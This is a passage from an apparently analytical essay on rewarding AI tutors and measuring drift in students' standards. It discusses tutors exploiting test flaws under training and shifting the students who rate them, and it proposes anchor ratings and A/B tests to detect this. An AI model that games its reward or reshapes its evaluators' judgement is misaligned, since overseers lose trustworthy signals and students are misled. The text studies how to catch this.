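Rewarding a tutor for what students can do at the end also restores its incentive to change them. After training, the tutor asked the student to justify answers in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%. The simulated student could not change its standards, but a real one might start to expect reasons from the tutor too, which most teachers would welcome. If the test contained only routine questions, the same reward could favour a tutor that taught students to want only a formula.

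For this reason, it seems safer to use transfer tests for choosing between a few finished versions than for training. Picking the best of five versions is far less likely to exploit a test's flaws than thousands of training updates are. If each student attempts one problem, a developer still needs about 1,470 students per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65% success rate from a 60% one.

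### Habits that earn nothing

Fresh judges and frozen standards may not change a tutor's habit of making remarks like "You'll know you've understood when it clicks." If such a remark doesn't affect the rating, neither method will discourage it. A shift penalty could, but only if the model of students predicts the remark's effect on them.

A simpler method is to tell the tutor not to describe what understanding feels like, then count how often it still does. But the tutor might convey the same idea in other words, so the developer also needs to check whether the students' standards have drifted.

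Anchors make it practical to test for drift. A company that already runs A/B tests could ask each student to rate the same flawed explanation at the end of a lesson. With about 380 students per version, it could detect a half-point difference between the versions' average ratings, whether the cause was selection, shared parameters or a habit. If students of the new version rated the flawed explanation higher, the company would have a reason to hold back the release, even if those students also approved of more of the tutor's own explanations.
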